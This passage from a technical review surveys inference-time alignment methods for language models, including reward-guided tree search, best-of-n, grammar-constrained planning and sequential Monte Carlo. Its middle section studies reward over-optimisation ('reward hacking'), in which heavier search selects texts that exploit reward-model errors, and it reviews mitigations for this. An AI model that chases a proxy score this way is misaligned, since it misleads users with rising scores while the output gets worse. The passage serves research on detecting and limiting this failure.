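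The most important comparison is with chunk beam search, an earlier method that also uses a small model to choose among a large model's chunks, so its column shows what the tree adds. On reviews, the tree adds very little. The reward there is a classifier's log-odds that the text is positive, so 4.53 corresponds to a probability of 98.9% and 4.78 to 99.2%. Training Llama-3-8B itself with DPO gave 4.82 without any search.

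The gains are larger on summaries. Ding and colleagues report a 15.9% improvement over chunk beam search for Llama-3-8B, from 1.89 to 2.19, but the percentage is meaningless because a reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero point. The small trained model's own summaries scored only 0.12, yet it improved a model that already scored 1.57, so a guide doesn't have to write well to be useful.

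On instruction-following tasks, tree search came first for six of the eight large models under each of two reward models. Chunk beam search came first for the other two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, under both. Even where tree search came first, it could score below the 1-billion-parameter guide model used alone. It raised the untuned Llama-3-8B from −9.15 to −7.56, while the guide scored −6.13.

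The reward model that judged the reviews and summaries had also labeled the preferences used to train the small model, so the guide was trained to favor what the judge scores highly. This overlap and the lack of human evaluation weaken the evidence on these two tasks. Ding and colleagues also don't state how many simulations they ran, so readers can't tell whether best-of-16 used comparable compute. They estimate that each simulation takes one pass of the large model, but this counts a whole chunk as a single pass, although generating L tokens takes L steps.

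### Copying the better drafts

Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024) score text with a full reward model in DARWIN, which appeared at the NAACL conference in 2025 as *Reward-Guided Tree Search for Inference Time Alignment of Large Language Models*. They object to methods such as ARGS that add a reward to each token's log-probability. Rewards have no fixed range, so the same weight can override the language model's probabilities on one prompt and have no effect on another. Scoring at every token may also push the output too hard towards text that the reward model scores highly.

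DARWIN writes several drafts in parallel. To make them differ, the language model first rewrites the user's instruction in several ways, and each draft answers a different version. Every m tokens, the reward model scores all unfinished drafts against the original instruction, and the program replaces the weaker ones with copies of the top k. If a rewrite turns a request for a story about cats into one about dogs, the resulting draft should get a low score and be replaced.

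Hung and colleagues call this a tree search, but it has no visit counts or exploration formula, and the program can't go back to a draft it has dropped. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* classifies DARWIN and ARGS as methods based on beam search, and criticizes them for spending the same effort on every part of the text. In KCTS, searching only the first five tokens gave most of the benefit, which supports that criticism.

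Hung and colleagues report that DARWIN beat best-of-n and ARGS on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, two chat benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers. It performed about as well as models trained on preferences. The comparison supports using rewards during generation, but does not show whether Monte Carlo tree search in particular helps.

### A model that scores its own text

Zhang and colleagues replace the external reward model with their Reward Transformer, which adds a small second channel to every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The channel has 35.7 million parameters in total and predicts the final reward at each token while the model generates. To train it, they sampled five responses per prompt and used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, to pick the best and the worst. The channel learned to give the best response a higher average score across its tokens than the worst.

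Their search, Streaming Looking Ahead, is also simpler than Monte Carlo tree search. It extends every leaf by the same number of chunks, to a fixed depth, and backs up the maximum value. Because the tree is balanced, a GPU can generate all the chunks at one depth in parallel. With four branches per node and 64 paths, the tree is three levels deep, so Zhang and colleagues estimate that decoding takes three times as long as usual. Total computation grows by much more than a factor of three, because the GPU still has to generate every branch.

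In the experiments, the tree had two branches per node, two levels and ten tokens per step. If the program reuses the chosen subtree, it generates about four tokens for every one it emits. That is far less search than the 50 simulations per token in earlier work. Zhang and colleagues compared the outputs on three sets of chat prompts with those of the same model under greedy decoding. The win rate counts a tie as half a win.

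| Method | Average win rate against untuned greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| Top-p sampling | 51.0% |
| Beam search, 4 beams | 45.7% |
| Search, no change to the language model | 79.7% |
| DPO training, greedy decoding | 82.6% |
| DPO training plus search | 89.4% |

The judge was ArmoRM, which had also labeled the training data, so the results show that the search found text that ArmoRM prefers. DPO training on the same pairs did slightly better than the search and needs no extra computation after training. Searching with the DPO-trained model beat greedy decoding from that model 74.3% of the time, so search still improved the output after training. Zhang and colleagues did not compare against best-of-n because they wanted methods that can show the answer while writing it, which best-of-n can't do.

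More depth helped, but more branches per node sometimes hurt. They blame noise in the predicted rewards, to which a maximum is especially sensitive.

Experiments on step length have had mixed results. Zhang and colleagues got worse results with longer steps. Ding and colleagues got their best reviews with single tokens and their best summaries with chunks of a few tokens. Hung and colleagues report on DARWIN's project page that win rates improved when they waited longer between replacements. The difference may come from the scorers, since Zhang and colleagues trained theirs to score every token, while DARWIN uses a reward model trained on complete responses. But this is only a guess, because the systems differ in many other ways.

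### Steering a story's plot

*COS(M+O)S* (Materzok, 2025), a story generator, uses the longest steps. Each story has 32 bullet points, and the first complete story appears after eight simulations, which suggests that each step adds about four points. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, first proposes how the plot might continue, then writes the next few points to match. The search ran 100 simulations per story on a single consumer graphics card, whereas a token-level search would barely cover the opening sentence in that many.

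The value model is a simple classifier that estimates the probability that a plot is good. One of its inputs is a "curiosity index", which rewards text for being moderately surprising. For each token, another language model calculates the surprisal S = −log₂ p, and the index averages

exp(−(S − 4)² / (2 · 0.6²))

The score peaks at 4 bits of surprisal, when the token had a probability of 1/16. It drops to 0.25 at a probability of 1/8 and is practically zero at 1/2. Predictable text therefore scores badly, whereas it would score well if low perplexity were treated as a sign of quality. The best peak depends on the model used to measure surprisal, and was around 10 bits with a much smaller model.

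The classifier separated good from bad test stories with an F1 score of 0.82. Many of the bad examples came from weaker language models, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognize those models' style. It also can't judge the beginning of a story, and the search doesn't use its scores until half of the story is written.

Materzok reports that 67% to 77% of human judgments favored the story the search rated highest. Eight readers gave 30 judgments on four pairs of stories, each made up of the search's highest-rated and lowest-rated completed stories. The result suggests that readers agree with the value model's ratings, but they never compared a story generated with search to one generated without it. Chance alone would produce a split of at least 20 to 10 in either direction, matching the lower end of the range, in about one experiment in ten. With only four pairs, even the upper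 end could depend on one unusually good or bad story.

Language models compared the searched stories with ordinary output, using 18 stories per method. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the searched stories 0.59 standard deviations above single attempts by the same 3-billion-parameter model (p = 0.09). It rated single attempts by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 0.06 standard deviations above the searched stories (p = 0.93). In pairwise comparisons, OpenAI's o1 rated the searched stories 1.5 standard deviations above the small model's single attempts.

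Materzok describes this as closing much of the gap to the 70-billion-parameter model but warns that the sample is small. Eighteen stories are too few to show that two methods are equal. The baselines also got one attempt each, while the search had 100 simulations, so best-of-n with the same classifier would have been a more informative baseline.

Materzok also trained the model on the plot ideas that scored highest in the search, then repeated the search with new prompts. The best value per story rose from 0.638 to 0.641 and then 0.646, a change no larger than the variation within a round. But the trained model found good plots sooner, taking about half as many simulations to improve on the first complete story's value by 20%.

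### Blocking what breaks the rules

None of the systems above can guarantee anything about the text. *SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2026) combines tree search with hard constraints. A grammar removes every token that would break a rule, and the search uses a reward to choose among the tokens that remain.

An ordinary grammar can enforce only the form of a list of actions, so it allows "Pick up red" even when another block is sitting on the red one. Albinhassan and colleagues use answer set grammars, which attach logical conditions to each grammar rule. A solver keeps track of all the ways to parse the text so far and allows a token only if at least one parse still satisfies every condition.

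Their main test is Blocksworld, a classic planning problem in which a robot hand rearranges blocks. In one of their example grammars, blue is on red, green is alone on the table, and the hand is empty. Suppose the goal is to put blue on green. The table shows the first step, using invented model probabilities and treating each word as one token.

| First word | Model's probability | Allowed? | Prior after removing illegal words |
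|---|---|---|---|
| pickup | 0.50 | Yes, green is free | 0.83 |
| stack | 0.25 | No, the hand is empty | 0 |
| unstack | 0.10 | Yes, blue is free | 0.17 |
| putdown | 0.10 | No, the hand is empty | 0 |
| end | 0.05 | No, the goal is not reached | 0 |

The search tries "pickup" first. The grammar then allows only "green", because blue isn't on the table and red isn't free. A greedy rollout completes the plan, using only legal tokens. If the plan never puts blue on green, the reward is negative, and its size depends on the estimated distance to the goal and the length of the plan. If untried tokens start at 0, a failure ranks below any untried token, so the search is likely to try "unstack" next. RecipeMC has the opposite problem, because even its mediocre texts score well above 0.

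After "unstack", the grammar allows only "blue" and then only "red". The hand now holds the blue block, and the rollout might continue "stack blue green, end". That plan solves the problem and gets the maximum reward of 1.

Removing illegal tokens leaves only 1 to 15 tokens at each node in these experiments, so the search doesn't need to cut the list to the k most probable. Rescaling also raises the priors of legal but unlikely tokens. In the example, the prior of "unstack" rises from 0.10 to 0.17, so the search tries it sooner.

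Rescaling has a drawback too, because it can hide a text's low probability. When only one token is legal, it gets a probability of 1 even if the model gave it 0.001. In a test of generating strings with strict patterns, adding a simple grammar to best-of-n lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.3% to 39.6%. Albinhassan and colleagues attribute the drop to this distortion of the probabilities.

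### Small models against reasoning models

Albinhassan and colleagues tested three Llama 3 models on 600 Blocksworld problems. The search could try up to 200 complete plans per problem. Best-of-n had the same limit for the two smaller models, but only 15 samples for the largest.

| Model | Greedy | Best-of-n | Rules and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.0% | 4.3% | 74.0% |
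| Llama, 8 billion | 2.0% | 27.3% | 90.3% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 23.2% | 48.8% | 96.8% |

Three reasoning models, working from the prompt alone, solved 94.5% (o1-preview), 96.5% (DeepSeek-R1) and 98.5% (o4-mini). The difference between o4-mini and the steered 70-billion-parameter model isn't statistically significant. On the string patterns, small Sudoku boards and graph coloring, even the 1-billion-parameter model reached 100%. All three reasoning models got 75% on graph coloring, but that test seems to have had only eight graphs, so each model would have missed two.

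The comparison is uneven because the search had a formal version of the rules, a reward that identifies correct plans, and a distance estimate from Pyperplan, a planning program. A conventional planner can solve such problems without a language model. The results show that rules and search can make a weak model reliable, but they don't show that the model has learned to plan.

A smaller experiment on 50 of the problems separates the rules from the search. For the 70-billion-parameter model, best-of-n had 50 samples here.

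| Method | 1 billion, no rules | 1 billion, rules | 70 billion, no rules | 70 billion, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 6% | 30% | 40% |
| Best-of-n | 6% | 56% | 66% | 90% |
| Tree search | 12% | 76% | 46% | 98% |

The greedy plans in the "rules" columns are all legal, but most fail to reach the goal. Adding the rules to best-of-n raises the small model's success rate by 50 percentage points, and replacing best-of-n with tree search raises it by another 20. For the large model, that replacement adds eight points, or four problems out of 50. Without the rules, best-of-n beats tree search with the large model, 66% to 46%. Tree search is therefore a clear improvement only when the rules have already removed the bad branches.

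On Blocksworld, the steered 70-billion-parameter model generated an average of 589 tokens per problem, compared with 1,545 for o4-mini and 2,346 for DeepSeek-R1. The rule checks added about 36 seconds per problem, and about two minutes on the string patterns, which produce deeper parse trees. In the worst case, the checking time grows exponentially.

Fine-tuning reduced the search effort. The 1-billion-parameter model tried an average of 71 plans per problem before training and 13 after training on all the available examples, while its accuracy rose from 76% to 88%. With greedy decoding, its accuracy never exceeded 16%, even after fine-tuning. A better prior leads the search to good plans sooner, but the rules and the reward are still needed to identify them.

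### From plans to prose

Blocksworld suits this method unusually well because a program can check both the rules and the goal. Albinhassan and colleagues had no reward to optimize when they tested models on writing JSON, so they used the grammar without the search. All outputs then had valid syntax, compared with 75% for the unguided 1-billion-parameter model and 96.9% for the 70-billion-parameter one. They say the method doesn't suit tasks such as summarization, where a text isn't simply valid or invalid.

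Combining hard rules with a reward could still be useful for prose with a few firm requirements, but only if a program can check those requirements exactly. In RecipeMC, for example, a hard rule could ensure that the chicken appears in the recipe, while the reward covers repetition and length. The designer would then not have to choose how much weight the reward gives to including the chicken.

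## Over-optimised rewards and cheaper alternatives, 2022 to 2026

In Blocksworld, a plan with the maximum reward solves the problem. But classifiers and reward models give high scores to a few texts that nobody wanted. Because a search looks for the highest score, a more extensive search is more likely to end on one of these texts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of a model's reviews are good and score 0.9, and that one in a thousand is junk that happens to score 1.0. The rest are mediocre and score 0.5 or less. Best-of-n returns junk whenever the sample contains any:

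| Samples | Chance of a good review | Chance of junk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 50 | 61% | 5% |
| 200 | 80% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 99% |

The average score rises with every row, but the chance of a good review peaks at about 150 samples and then falls. Someone who saw only the scores would miss the decline. This pattern is reward over-optimisation, which many papers call reward hacking.

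### The distance formula for best-of-n

Measuring over-optimisation takes a huge number of quality judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then used each small model to pick the highest-scoring of n texts (best-of-n). As n grew, the large model's score for the chosen texts rose and then fell.

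They plotted these scores against the distance from the original model, measured as the KL divergence in nats:

distance = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If u is a text's position in a ranking of all possible texts by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, then best-of-n multiplies that text's probability by n · uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 samples must all rank below it. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the texts that best-of-n returns. The average of ln u over those texts is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

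For n = 50, the distance is ln 50 − 49/50, or about 2.93 nats. It grows slowly with n, to 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000.

The large model's score followed the curve d · (α − β · d), where d is the square root of the distance, and α and β depend on the small reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level when d is twice as large, which is four times the distance. If the peak came at n = 50, best-of-n would lose the whole gain only at about 11.7 nats, which takes about 340,000 samples.

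Larger reward models and more training data both raised the large model's score. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small reward models were barely better than chance, whatever their size.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound. If a model can produce only two texts, each with probability one half, the distance never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the program draws. The formula is accurate when the same text is unlikely to turn up twice. If no text has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 50 is at most 0.005 nats. This condition holds for most prose, but not for very short or predictable answers.

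### Choosing a budget for a tree search

Tree search has no equally simple formula. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of complete texts, while the output of a tree search also depends on the priors, the exploration constant, the scores of fragments and the rule for choosing a token.

The distance from the original model can also mislead. A search without rollouts that always emits the most visited token is deterministic, so all its probability falls on one text x, and its distance is −ln p(x). For a 98-token review with the perplexity of 5.69 that Chaffin and colleagues measured, that is about 170 nats, though the figure is rough because they measured perplexity with a separate model. Greedy decoding is also deterministic, and at the perplexity of 1.50 that Holtzman and colleagues found, a greedy text of the same length is 40 nats away, even though greedy decoding uses no reward. Gao and colleagues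 warn against using the distance to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning needed a much larger distance than best-of-n did.

So 50 simulations per token can't be converted into a safe or unsafe number of nats. Anyone choosing a budget has to run the search at several sizes on the same prompts, have people or a separately trained classifier judge the results, and stop increasing the budget when the judged quality stops improving. The guiding score can't show when to stop, because it can keep rising after the text has stopped improving.

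### When does more searching backfire?

An imperfect reward doesn't necessarily make the text worse. Gao and colleagues consider a reward equal to the true quality plus independent random error, both normally distributed. If quality and error have the same variance, half of a text's apparent advantage is real on average. The text then improves less than its score does, but a higher score still means a better text on average.

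Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out how other kinds of error affect best-of-n. An extreme score can come from an excellent text or an enormous error. If the errors follow a bell curve, enormous ones are so rare that an excellent text is the more likely cause, and quality keeps improving with more samples. If large errors are somewhat more frequent (a Laplace distribution), quality levels off. If the errors have a heavy tail, a bad text is nearly as likely as a good one to get an extreme score, so the score no longer helps to tell them apart and quality falls back to that of a random sample. Quality can fall even lower if the reward makes its largest errors on bad texts, even when the errors follow a bell curve.

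Only the highest-scoring texts matter for this. With n = 64, the chosen text comes from the top 1% of the model's output nearly half the time. A reward model can therefore do well on a benchmark that averages over ordinary texts and still fail on the high-scoring texts that get selected. A search that scores 4,900 fragments for one review probably reaches further into the top of the range, though the comparison is loose because fragments from one tree are not independent samples.

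Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state that true quality under best-of-n sampling has at most one turning point as n grows, which would make the best n easy to find. The theorem is too broad as stated, because if average quality rises, falls and rises again along the ranking by score, the best-of-n curve can do the same. Gui and colleagues prove instead that the best-of-n curve has no more turning points than average quality has along that ranking.

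Gui and colleagues examined 13 real reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of responses by score was at least as good as the average response. The six exceptions were all in code generation. With one reward model, accuracy was highest at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With another, InternLM2-7B, every increase in n reduced accuracy, which fell by 17.1 points in total.

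That is reassuring for small budgets, but a result from 32 responses may not hold at 1,000. The tasks also had right answers, whereas a similar audit of tone or story quality would need people to judge the highest-scoring texts.

### Remedies and their measured effect

The simplest remedy is to stop adding samples when the true score peaks. HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, uses a sample of texts with both rewards and true scores to calculate the n at which one more sample stops helping. It can also tune a softer form of best-of-n, which picks a text at random with probability proportional to exp(λ · reward), so a smaller λ relies less on the reward. In a test that reversed the reward for the top 5% of texts, the softer selection gave 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 samples on. HedgeTune does need true scores, but only for a one-time sample.

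Gui and colleagues used labeled responses in the same way, to set a maximum n for each combination of task and reward model. On responses not used for calibration, this cap improved accuracy by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and by 0.9 points across all 65. Soft selection did about as well. A standard measure of how well the reward model ranks responses predicted where a cap would help almost as reliably as the new measure.

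Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, looked for a method that can use unlimited samples safely. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a better model is

shortfall ≲ C/n + ε · √n

Here ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary texts, and C measures how rarely the language model writes what the better model would write. The first term shrinks with n because good texts become more likely to appear. The second grows because selection can exploit more of the reward model's errors. The best n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving ε raises the best n by only about 60%.

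Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, accepts a text with a probability proportional to how far its reward exceeds a threshold. In the invented example with junk reviews, a threshold of 0.5 gives good reviews a weight of 0.4 and junk a weight of 0.5. Good reviews are 20 times as common, so the method returns a good review about 94% of the time. Drawing more samples doesn't change these odds, whereas best-of-n returns junk whenever its samples include any. InferenceTimePessimism needs about 59 samples on average to accept a text.

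Huang and colleagues tested the new method on school math problems with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and up to 8,192 samples. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the two strongest reward models, the methods did about equally well, raising accuracy by 12% to 13%. The comparison favored the new method because the researchers tuned its setting but fixed n at the maximum for best-of-n.

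Block later co-wrote a partial defense of best-of-n, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). It judges methods by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the chosen text, instead of average true reward, and it judges a reward model by how often it ranks two texts wrongly. By these measures, best-of-n with the right n is as good as any method that only samples and scores. Too large an n can still do harm, so the paper proposes a regularized version whose guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows.

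In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower the reward of unusual texts. They train a small network on typical responses to predict the reward model's internal activations. The network predicts poorly on texts unlike those responses, where the reward model is probably unreliable too, so they subtract the prediction error from the reward. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, first at the best n and then at n = 512.

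| Selection by | School math | Competition math | Mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward minus prediction error | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Lowest prediction error, no reward | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The correction helped on all three tasks, even though the small network was trained only on school math. But choosing the most typical answer without the reward model (last row) beat using the reward model alone on every task, and beat the combination on two of the three. Huang and colleagues saw the 5.6% drop with this same reward model, which dates from 2023 and has 1.4 billion parameters. Results on school math also declined with two newer reward models of about a billion parameters or fewer. With a 4-billion-parameter reward model that Gui and colleagues tested on competition math,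 results were still improving at n = 256.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust how cautiously they select a response for each prompt. They estimate how heavy the upper tail of the rewards is, then choose a rule between best-of-n and pessimistic selection. They report improvements over fixed rules on math, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

All of these experiments selected among complete, independent samples. A tree search could subtract the prediction error from each score before the backup step, but for a soft requirement the penalty might remove the text the user wants. For example, if the model rarely writes cheerful reviews of bad films, a cheerful one is atypical and might be penalised. Training the small network on real cheerful reviews, rather than on the model's own output, might avoid this.

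### One step or one block at a time

A perfect value model would make the tree unnecessary. If the program knew how every candidate token would turn out, it could choose the next one without looking further. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, build on this idea. They sample the next token z from

π(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(λ · V(z))

V(z) is the value of the text once z is added, and λ sets the strength of the steering. At each token, this rule provably gives the best balance between the expected reward and the distance from the original model.

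They trained V in two ways. In the first, V learns to predict the final reward from every unfinished version of a text. The second, CD-Q, relies on the fact that a fragment's value equals the average of the values one token later, weighted by the language model's probabilities. It trains V to match that average, and uses the actual reward only at the end of the text.

The blockwise version of controlled decoding (CD) samples K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest value, and repeats. When the reward was the length of the reply, CD-Q with six candidates per block gave about the same length and distance from the base model as best-of-50. But length is an unusually easy reward to predict. On summaries and on helpful, harmless dialogue, blockwise selection beat the trained alternatives but not best-of-n. Part of the gap with best-of-n on dialogue is probably due to the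 value models' lower accuracy. They picked the preferred response 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model they were trained on.

The distances need care too, because Mudgal and colleagues used an upper bound for blockwise selection:

distance ≤ (number of blocks) · [ln K − (K − 1)/K]

For K = 6 and three blocks, the bound is 2.88 nats, close to the 2.93 for best-of-50. With the same K, the bound for a 128-token reply is 3.8 nats with 32-token blocks and 123 nats with one-token blocks. They found that shorter blocks gave a worse balance between quality and distance. Some of that may come from the bound, which adds the full amount for every choice, even if the choice barely matters.

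Mudgal and colleagues describe their method as a tree search of depth one, and say that running large models takes too much compute to search deeper. A deeper tree can correct mistakes in the value model V by checking the text that follows, so it helps most when V is poor on short fragments but reliable a few tokens later. The French reviews in the PPL-MCTS experiments fit this description, since rollouts of only five tokens made the search clearly more accurate.

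### Sampling in proportion to the reward

Tree search and best-of-n look for one high-scoring text, whereas sequential Monte Carlo aims to sample from the reward-weighted distribution p(x) · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is a non-negative score. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) applied it to steering in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* and reported that it needs about as much computation as beam search.

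The program keeps N unfinished texts, called particles, and repeats three steps:

1. Extend every particle by a token sampled from the language model.
2. Multiply each particle's weight by Φ(new text)/Φ(old text), so a particle gains weight if the new token improved its score.
3. Draw N particles at random from the current ones, in proportion to their weights, and reset the weights to be equal.

If four unfinished reviews have weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the third step gives them an average of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2 copies. DARWIN also copies its better drafts but always keeps the top k. Here, a weak opening can survive the random draw, so the final set approximates the target distribution as N grows.

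Sampling from the target can return text that fails the constraint. In the ingredient-list example from the start, list A, which lacks chicken, is five times as probable as list B, and the discriminator scores them 0.05 and 0.95. If these are the only two lists, a search for the peak always returns B, while perfect sampling from the target returns A 21% of the time. Squaring the discriminator's score reduces this to 1.4%. The user can set how strict to be by choosing the exponent, and the remaining variety reflects the language model's own probabilities.

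*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) adds hard constraints. Its method blocks illegal tokens, then multiplies each particle's weight by the total probability the legal ones had before blocking. If the only legal token had a probability of 0.001, the weight drops by a factor of a thousand. This fixes the fault that Albinhassan and colleagues noticed in best-of-n with a grammar, where blocking tokens hides how improbable a text is. The method applies slower checks, such as running unfinished code on a test case, through Φ.

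This let small open models outperform models more than eight times as large on data-science code, database queries, goal inference and molecule design. With five to ten times fewer particles, it also beat methods that check only complete outputs. In these tasks, a program can detect many errors early. Prose with a soft requirement gives weaker signals, so the reduction in particles may well be smaller.

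Like beam search, the method can't return to an opening once every copy of it has disappeared, and after many rounds all the particles may descend from the same few openings. A good forecast of the final score reduces this risk. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) trains "twist" functions to make this forecast, and they serve as value models. The paper also measures the KL divergence between the sampler and the target in both directions. One direction is large when the sampler produces texts that are unlikely under the target, and the other is large when it misses texts that the target includes. The second would be large for a tree search that returns the same excellent review every time.

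### Comparisons at equal cost

With direct scoring, extending one particle by one token takes about as much computation as one simulation. A search with 50 simulations per token therefore takes about as much computation as running 50 particles, but the particles can run in parallel.

None of these studies compares tree search, blockwise selection and sequential Monte Carlo using the same amount of compute while measuring accuracy, fluency and diversity. The partial comparisons gave mixed results. Mudgal and colleagues fixed the number of parallel candidates at 4, 8 or 16. For reply length, blockwise selection from the original model beat best-of-n from a DPO-trained model at equal distance from the original model. On dialogue, the two methods tied when both used the DPO-trained model and four candidates. Results were also mixed between tree search and best-of-n. In Blocksworld with the largest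 model, for example, tree search beat best-of-n only with the rules, and did worse without them.

Blocksworld measures only whether a plan works, and Mudgal and colleagues use the distance as a stand-in for fluency and other abilities. Diversity, the least studied of the three, matters little for a single reply but a great deal when generating thousands of training examples.

### Asking in the prompt

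The alternative that needs the least compute is to prompt the model for the text you want. Researchers were sceptical of this in 2023. *PREADD* (2023) reports that telling a model not to write a certain kind of text often doesn't work, and Lew and colleagues say that models are hard or impossible to control reliably with prompts alone.

*PREADD* adjusts the strength of a prompt. It computes each token's log-probability with and without the instruction, multiplies the difference by α, and adds the result to the log-probability without the instruction. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary prompting. If the instruction raises the probability of "wonderful" from 0.02 to 0.04, then α = 2 raises it to 0.08 before rescaling. The method takes two passes of the language model per token and needs no reward function, but it can only amplify an effect that the instruction already has.

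The older sentiment experiments can't show how prompting compares with search today, because they used GPT-2, which wasn't trained to follow instructions. More recent results mostly favor simply prompting a capable model over using search with a weaker one. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, the instruction-trained Llama-3-8B followed instructions far better without guidance than the untuned version did with tree search. In Blocksworld, o4-mini with only a prompt matched a 70-billion-parameter model that used formal rules and search.

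These tasks provide little evidence about how well a method can meet a demand such as "slightly ironic, but never unkind", which is hard partly because success is hard to judge. A fair test would put the requirement in a current model's prompt, then have people judge the results of a single reply, best-of-n and tree search at equal compute.

Prompting also helps the search, because a good instruction raises the prior probabilities of suitable tokens. The search can take hundreds of simulations to first try an improbable token, so adding one sentence to the prompt could make most of those simulations unnecessary.

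### Searching a model that someone else hosts

A company that hosts a model decides what its interface returns, and the methods differ in what they need:

| Method | What the interface must return |
|---|---|
| Prompting, best-of-n | Complete texts |
| Blockwise selection, sequential Monte Carlo without blocked tokens | Continuations of any given opening |
| One-step guidance, token-level tree search | Probabilities of the likely next tokens after any given opening |
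| Sequential Monte Carlo with blocked tokens | Probabilities of all the legal next tokens |

An interface that returns only the five most probable tokens limits every node of the tree to five children, even if the user wants a larger k. If it returns no probabilities, a token-level search with PUCT is impossible. A program could still build a tree from sampled chunks and treat them as equally likely, but it would lose the prior.

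Even with full access, token-level search can take thousands of requests to write a single review. Each expansion is a separate request that has to wait for the results of earlier ones, whereas best-of-50 sends all 50 of its requests at the same time. Token-level search is therefore practical mainly on open-weight models that users run on their own hardware, where every probability is available and the program can keep the model's intermediate results in memory between simulations.
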